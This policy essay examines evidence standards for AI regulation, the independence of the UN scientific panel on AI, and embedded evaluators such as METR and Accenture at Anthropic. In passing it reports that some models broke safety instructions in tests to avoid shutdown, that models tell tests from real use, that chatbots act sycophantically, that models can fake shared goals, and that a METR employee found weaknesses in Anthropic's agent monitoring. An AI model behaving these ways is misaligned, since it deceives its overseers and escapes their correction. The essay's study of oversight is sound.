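A government that accepts every finding in the report must still decide how much evidence it needs before acting. The UN's scientific panel on AI also raised this evidence dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

In 2024, Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in an online article that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said something similar when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year: the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

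Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good record is weak evidence against failures that have not happened before; for example, the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

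They also suspect some people's motives. They print three unattributed pleas for more evidence and invite readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic writing in 1990, and members of Congress opposing the California bill in 2024. The passages are hard to tell apart, which is a good reason to be wary of such pleas. But it does not show that the members of Congress were wrong, because people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is weak.

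Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. In early 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, fully required independent risk assessments of the most advanced models.

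A reporting rule needs less evidence to justify it than a ban does if it costs less. To use invented figures, suppose a danger would do £1 billion of harm if real, and could be prevented by either a reporting rule costing £10 million or a ban costing £500 million. The reporting rule is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%, but the ban is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 50%.

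The minister considering tests for biological misuse could use this distinction. Requiring companies to run the tests and publish the results would be process regulation, which she could justify while the danger was still uncertain. Forbidding the release of any model that failed would be substantive regulation, which would require better evidence. The line is not always clear. If a company may not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it, and only two laboratories can do the work, a process rule will keep products off the market for months. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registering a model costs little, but independent assessments cost more and would burden smaller companies most.

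They also criticized the 2024 article for not disclosing the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. A policymaker reading a call for caution about regulation would want to know about these ties, even though they do not refute the argument.

The two sides had moved closer by July 2025, when Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a new version in *Science*. They listed many of their commercial ties, acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation, and urged governments to help produce evidence instead of waiting for it. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues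 had asked for much the same measures. Bommasani and Casper both later wrote for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The standard of proof for stricter rules remains in dispute. The *Science* article recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for old problems. But Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, so anyone who insists on firm evidence of it can postpone a rule indefinitely.

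The *Science* article also suggests deciding in advance how to respond. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. The minister could announce now that companies will have to restrict a model if novices using it complete a dangerous laboratory procedure at a specified rate. She would still have to choose the rate, and therefore how much risk to accept, but she would choose before any company had a product at stake.

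Such a trigger works only if the tests are reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release. A minister who relies on a trigger should therefore also decide in advance what to do if evaluators say they no longer trust the results.

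## Independence from states and industry: the UN panel on AI

One government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and another government could leave it by declining to sign. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI that belongs to all its member states and, at least on paper, takes no instructions from them. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

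A minister in a country with few AI experts could distrust the panel because she suspects that powerful governments, or AI companies, softened its findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, treat these as separate problems and argue that the panel has not shown how it deals with either. Keeping governments out can also make industry influence harder to control. Governments often write the rules that make experts declare their business ties, so without them the panel may end up policing its own conflicts of interest.

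### How the IPCC handles governments

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains that in the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the report. Governments approve the summary line by line, and scientists can veto errors. A delegation may get an unwelcome sentence softened or dropped, as Britain tried to do with the temperature targets on the "burning embers" chart, but it cannot rewrite the underlying chapters.

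Tucker and colleagues consider this approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of its funding. A full assessment cycle takes six or seven years. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

Governments also decide the IPCC's procedures, through a plenary of all member states. These procedures include the policy on conflicts of interest, so the scientists themselves don't set the rules that apply to, for example, a colleague who owns shares in an oil company.

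### A panel without a plenary

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. Guterres proposed 40 candidates, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them. No country may have more than two members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. In March 2026 they elected as co-chairs Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, whose other posts were mentioned earlier.

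The panel must produce an annual report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. It may also issue thematic briefs on urgent issues, though Oweke says these receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI.

Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so his account of the talks comes from one side. He recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping large technology companies at a distance. Because governments could not agree on detailed rules, they passed a vague resolution that did not give the panel a plenary. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the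 procedures themselves.

Keeping governments out in this way weakened the panel's protection against company influence. States set the conflict-of-interest policy that IPCC scientists must follow, whereas the UN panel's officers write the rules for their own colleagues, some of whom work for AI companies.

The panel's funding creates a similar difficulty. The panel relies on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. If all member states funded the panel together, no single donor would have much influence, but the panel would depend on governments that often pay the UN late, as Guterres complained at the report's launch.

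Governments also wanted to insulate the panel from the UN's own offices, which compete with one another for mandates and donations. Oweke says states were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates it anyway, with staff from other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Tucker and colleagues had asked whether states filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's summary, and according to the UN they do not.

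### What the panel told governments

The panel released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July, just before the first Global Dialogue. Ressa said at the launch that members wrote it in about a month and a half (United Nations transcript).

The UN panel's main claim is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. No scientific method can guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and some models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

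Members also describe benefits, usually with conditions. For example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, in places where a care network could treat the patients it identified. The panel lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it adds to the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

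Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats the everyday harms of existing systems more thinly, which matches the research interests of its most prominent members. This is only partly fair. Of the seven subject chapters, one covers human rights and democracy, another culture and children, and a third health, education and farming. But the launch alone would have given readers the impression that Tucker and colleagues describe, because Ressa's three headlines were that the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. Members have not explained how they chose or ranked their topics, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order reflects the evidence or the members' own interests.

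The panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". When reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs on this, Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He said people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had advised the panel to keep the two separate. He added that he and Ressa are both active in policy discussions outside the panel.

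This is close to the linear model, but the panel did not manage to follow it. In the chapter on democracy, members call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of online systems "the most urgent governance shift required". Elsewhere they write that companies need legal incentives to build safer products, and suggest that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help" poorer countries and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for governments and developers to talk. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's proposed response to concentration, which is a little stronger than "may help".

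These suggestions are policy preferences, even if many readers will agree with them. Whether to regulate the design of a social network depends partly on how one weighs free expression against manipulation, and the panel does not show how it weighed them. That brings the passage close to stealth issue advocacy. The suggestions about a fund and a platform raise a different concern, because both would enlarge the role of the organization whose staff support the panel. Members may have reached these two suggestions independently, but the suggestions would be more convincing if the panel also presented the alternatives.

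### Recording dissent

The panel says in a disclaimer that its report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions are not quite consistent, because the disclaimer would be unnecessary if all forty members had agreed to every sentence.

The disclaimer could cover very different situations. Suppose the report has 40 main findings and each of the 40 members rejects a different one, leaving every finding with 39 supporters. Or 15 members might reject the same finding, say on loss of control, and accept the rest. A minister would want to know which it was, and Tucker and colleagues are right that she cannot find out. The panel has not said how many members must agree before it calls something a consensus.

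Members report disagreements among outside researchers, especially economists. They cite both an estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. They are less forthcoming about disagreements over loss of control. The UK government says the earlier, UK-commissioned report highlighted areas of dissent, and its 2026 edition states that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible. The UN panel omits this view, although Bengio chaired that report too.

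The panel could print the number of members who supported each main finding, with a short signed statement from those who did not. A member whose employer or government disliked a finding might then come under pressure to object. But members face the same pressure under consensus, where one holdout can get a sentence weakened or removed without readers learning of it. With signed dissents, the sentence stays in place and the objector has to give a reason.

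Governments could dissent in the same way. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a council of 40 states that could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members approved, so 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding unless the experts could refuse. The footnotes are the better idea because they would let a government record its objection without changing the scientists' text.

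### Whose evidence the panel used

The panel warns that AI developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose which results to share. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel itself relies on developers' evidence without saying how it corrects for this.

Their criticism is too broad. They mention benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months, but the main chart of scores uses data from the research group Epoch AI, and the estimate comes from METR. Neither is an AI developer, though evaluators depend on developers in other ways.

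The criticism fits other passages better. Members write that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", but their only source is a blog post by the head of Google, so they are applying one company's account of itself to the whole industry. A page on cybersecurity describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It draws mainly on announcements by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which had used the model to find bugs in its Firefox browser. Relying on the developers' evidence is less of a problem here, because programmers can examine a flaw once a company has disclosed it, whereas outsiders cannot inspect Google's code to check how much of it AI wrote.

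The panel probably had little choice but to rely on developers for some of its evidence. Companies are the first to know what their new models can do, and a panel that writes a report in six weeks cannot wait for universities to repeat the work. The IPCC's long cycle leaves more time for independent studies to appear. A fast panel could at least label each important figure as coming from a developer, a developer's partner or someone with no stake in it.

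Tucker and colleagues do not mention the most awkward example. The panel reports that an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution", without naming the product or the country. It cites a magazine article, and only the article's web address shows that the assistant comes from Sber Health and runs on GigaChat, the language model of the Russian bank Sberbank. One of the panel's members, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank.

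There is no evidence that Neznamov chose the example, and the accuracy figure may well be right. But readers cannot take a member's interest in a product into account without knowing whose product it is. Because the Russian state owns most of Sberbank, the example is relevant to independence from both states and industry.

### Employers and donors

Oweke doubts that the panel can resist the influence of large technology companies when four of its forty members have their main jobs at American ones. Based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the four are probably Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The count covers only American companies, so it leaves out Neznamov and Multiverse Computing co-founder Román Orús. Some members also have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs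 an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese cabinet, and Japan is one of the panel's donors.

These biographies are on the UN's website, but the report lists members only by name and country. An official who reads the PDF learns that Barral is from France but not that she leads research at Google DeepMind. The report could easily list employers on the same page.

If the panel publishes only what every member accepts, as Ressa's description implies, any one member can keep a sentence out, so the four could block text even though the other thirty-six outnumber them. Smoothing over disagreement therefore makes the members' employers matter more. There is no sign that the four used such a veto. The report contains blunt passages about concentrated power and about safety that depends on "developer goodwill", which their employers are unlikely to have welcomed.

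Excluding everyone with industry ties would also deprive the panel of knowledge, since people inside the companies see models and test results that outsiders do not. Morse and colleagues would have kept such people off the main expert committee but allowed up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. Three would be a larger share of a working group than the four are of the UN panel, but they would have less power over the final text.

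The donors have also drawn criticism. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel names its funders but does not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. They say this is not evidence of capture. In the same article, Dignum discloses that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the editors disclose that they too have received money from the Omidyar Network.

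In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed made a stronger charge in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026), reporting that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Acknowledging a conflict of interest is not the same as admitting bias, and a tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company. Such a tie would matter more if the funder still owned shares, or if its money came with conditions about the panel's work. The United Nations report lists donors but does not settle either question, so the obvious reply would be to publish the terms of each contribution.

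### Who gets to see a declaration

The United Nations statement on the panel says that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The UN's general regulations for experts on mission also govern their conduct. The statement does not say who reads the disclosures, whether the public will see them, or when a member must step aside.

Other international bodies have answered these questions in different ways. The first three rows below follow Tucker and colleagues' description.

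| Body | How it handles experts' interests | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database | The declaration itself, at any time |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports | The interests disclosed for that piece of work |
| IPCC | Has a standing committee review confidential declarations | Only that a committee exists and has a procedure |
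| UN panel on AI | Requires members to disclose interests | Members' main jobs, from short biographies |

Each arrangement protects against something different. A public database lets journalists and rival scientists notice interests that officials missed, but it exposes experts' private finances, so some good candidates may refuse to serve. Disclosure before a meeting gives people a chance to object to someone's role. Confidential review may encourage experts to be more candid, and it lets a committee decide what to do about an interest, while a database only discloses it. But outsiders then have to trust the committee, and the UN panel has yet to gain that trust.

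Tucker and colleagues recommend that every member publicly declare their interests and that a standing committee be able to require members to step aside. Both measures seem right for this panel. The case for publishing declarations is stronger than at the IPCC because no plenary of states supervises the rules, so outsiders have to do some of the checking. A committee is useful because AI experts will have many interests to declare, most of them harmless, and someone has to pick out the few that matter. For example, a Microsoft employee could reasonably help write about farming but stay out of the passage on the cloud computing market.

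None of these systems alone would have caught the Sberbank example. Neznamov's job was already public, but a reader could connect it to the health assistant only by finding out who made the assistant. A committee that checked drafts against members' declarations might have noticed the connection. The panel could set one up before its next annual report, which is due at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

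### Whether a neutral tone protects companies

A panel can be free of commercial ties and still write in a way that suits companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel did this because its members tried to sound neutral. He compares its definition of AI with the OECD's from 2019, which described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention who sets their objectives.

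Salvaggio finds the same habit in the panel's account of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The panel's members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the tendency by training their models on people's ratings of answers, and that executives then released the models. His version is more useful to a regulator because it identifies decisions that somebody could make differently.

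He goes too far in saying that the people responsible are effectively absent from the report. He quotes one line attributing harm to design and deployment decisions and calls it fleeting, but the report contains others. The panel's members call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and write that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and when to release a model.

Still, the panel's use of names supports him better than its definition does. Members name AlphaFold when they describe advances in biology, and Anthropic's Mythos when they describe finding software flaws. They do not name the chatbot's maker when they describe a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after intense conversations with a chatbot. When they describe Romania's annulled presidential election, they call the social network that reportedly favoured one candidate "the platform", and only the reference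 list identifies it as TikTok.

Caution is understandable when a case is in court or a company denies the claim, but the panel could name the company and report its denial, as it already reports the denial of the platform it leaves unnamed. Salvaggio's model is the IPCC, whose scientists state every time that human activity causes global warming. That is a finding about causes, not a recommendation. The UN panel could be equally direct about which company built a product and chose to release it, since no government delegates review its text line by line and could remove the name.

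## Independence from the companies being evaluated

The UN panel warned that AI developers mostly design their own safety tests and choose which results to share. Outside evaluators could correct for this, but they need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or its training records. If the company dislikes what they write, it can refuse them access next time.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money avoids the most familiar form of influence, but three others remain. The evaluator may soften a finding to keep its access. Its staff may have friends at the company or hope to work there. The company may also have the right to edit or block what the evaluator publishes.

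METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does refuse it. In 2026 METR worked inside Anthropic and published much of what outsiders need to judge the other three.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still make the team remove some sensitive information.

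METR's most important study there, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, began before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

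METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

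Outsiders could not have done this study. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The data on unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. The assessment also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

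A reader with only the published figures could defend any estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's conclusion is narrower, partly because it draws on redacted evidence that nobody else can check. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same data might therefore have settled on a different number, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

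Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since competitors would like to know how it uses AI to speed up research. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and here only Anthropic and METR know what was removed.

METR had accepted worse terms shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That resolves the concern about this review, but outsiders may never hear about reviews that a company vetoes.

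Companies do not always redact so heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Two versions of the August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In an August report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97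 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but the public did not learn how doubtful Anthropic was. Only someone with access to both versions could have made this criticism of the public wording. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

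The criticism is better evidence of METR's independence than its headline finding. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down. METR's figure supported him. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. So a finding of rapid progress was not obviously unwelcome to the company.

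### The critics' case

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges calls the comparison a lie meant to sabotage regulation. The essay offers no evidence about Amodei's intentions, but it is right that the comparison is misleading, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law.

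Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR says it is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of leading AI companies or gifts made at their direction. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to its *Updates*.

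METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which means free use of the companies' models. Gyges replies that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that those given to METR could be worth millions. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, so they are less of a temptation than cash. But if a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy them or do less research.

The more serious allegation, made by Gyges, is that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient meant the money for METR. METR's page names neither RAND nor Coefficient among its supporters, but it mentions "many others", so the list does not settle the question. METR's confidentiality policy does not help either, since it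 covers funding and relationships with AI companies (METR, 2026).

If the claim is right, the grant would equal about a seventh of the $71 million. A donor who wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic would still have to go through RAND to pressure an evaluator with many other supporters, which seems a weak way to influence a particular study. The grant would matter more if the same investors' money also funded many of METR's other grants, but outsiders could check that only if METR published the amounts.

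Evaluators' friendships with company staff may affect their independence more than their donors do. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This is a good idea because an outsider is better placed than METR or its critics to decide which friendships matter.

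In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the field more broadly. He describes billionaires who both invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an environmental watchdog with the same links to BP and Shell. He also quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which includes a test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less.

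The oil comparison is fair as a point about appearances, but it is a weaker guide to which way any bias would run, because people who fund AI safety usually want someone to look for dangers. METR's opponents suspect it of opposite faults. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, whose members the White House accuses of exaggerating the danger. Gyges and Bak-Coleman worry that evaluators will be too gentle with the companies.

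People who fear AI and people who want to please Amodei might both be inclined to reach the November finding that progress had accelerated. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the finding surprised the team, it is less likely to reflect their hopes or fears.

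### Unwelcome findings

METR's defenders can point to its May review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR prepared an updated review, but METR also published its original review and told readers to start with that one.

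Companies have also invited METR employees to attack their defences. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Another did the same at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low in both of its reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research. That may well have been correct, but a company can tolerate an evaluator who criticizes its reasoning and accepts its conclusion. Telling Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use would be a much harder test of the relationship, and METR has not yet done that in either review.

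Readers who suspect METR of being too friendly to the companies it evaluates should discount its reassuring findings more than its warnings. Suppose half of all models have a serious problem, and a strict evaluator judges 90% of models correctly, whether or not they have one. If she reports a problem, there is a 90% chance that it exists, and if she reports none, there is a 10% chance that one does. A friendlier evaluator makes the same judgements but keeps quiet about half the problems she finds. Her warnings are still right 90% of the time, but when she reports no problem, the chance that one exists is 37% rather than 10%.

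Even a reader who doubts METR's independence should therefore give nearly full weight to its criticism of the August report, but discount its agreement that the models posed little catastrophic risk.

The other defence of METR is that few people could replace it. Anthropic says evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals. People usually learn this at an AI company or in the small community around it, where they also make friends. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR has the expertise, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its November study.

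### Accenture

Anthropic has also hired a much bigger evaluator with fewer social ties to the field. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator that would attack its newest models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or governments, but neither source existed yet.

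Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that Accenture was creating a business group for Anthropic's products and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's main model. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, its consultants would have to explain the flaw to the customers they had sold Claude to.

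| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Takes donations but no company cash; uses free tokens | Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and Accenture sells services built on Claude |
| Access | Anthropic can end it | Anthropic can end it, along with the payments |
| Personal ties | Some staff have friends at AI companies | Many colleagues earn their living from Claude |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | No common standard says what evaluators must report |

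Accenture can supply far more people than METR and is large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic as a customer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that it had made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, so it does not depend on one AI company. But working with both gives it a commercial interest in the reputation of the whole industry. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Even if Accenture as a whole meets that standard, the team doing the evaluation may not, since Anthropic pays for its work.

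### Writing rules for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes METR, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reviews the standard's rules on conflicts of interest and objects to nearly all of them. Bak-Coleman says the document is about 19 pages long and almost entirely omits the large literature on conflicts of interest in medicine, where the editors of leading journals need only about a page.

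AEF-1 asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. In his best example, METR's November study, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. He learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. Other evaluators may not volunteer this information, so the standard should ask about recent jobs and current negotiations.

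Under another clause, the company under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman points out that this allows control by a competitor. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the arrangement. An investment is not necessarily control, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic directs Goodfire's work. When American heart specialists write medical guidelines, they sensibly let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

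AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest clearly. Its detailed questions cover shares owned by a spouse or dependent, but Bak-Coleman complains that they omit other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister, who works at the company, and none of the specific questions covers this. The general duty to disclose arguably would, but only if the evaluator recognized the gift as a conflict. METR's disclosure of its social ties shows that an organization can report friendships without naming the friends.

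His last two objections concern donors and future access. He says the standard does not make evaluators disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. That would be easy to fix, at least for large donors, because an evaluator could ask them and publish the answers. Future access is much harder to fix, because every evaluator who wants to return has a reason to please the company. Disclosing this doesn't help, since readers already know it. A contract could guarantee access for, say, two years, whatever the evaluator published. But only a law could stop the company from choosing someone more agreeable when the contract ended.

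The American government has so far relied on promises. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could claim to have kept that promise with an arrangement like METR's or a very different one like Accenture's. A rule meant to secure independence would have to specify who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and who decides what to publish.

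### Pooling the money

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, would take the first two of these decisions away from the company:

1. Each leading AI company pays a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At their suggested rate of 0.05%, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each.
2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
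3. The fund decides who counts as a qualified assessor, chooses one for each company and pays it.
4. Assessors rotate after a set period, so that none works with the same company for too long.
5. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

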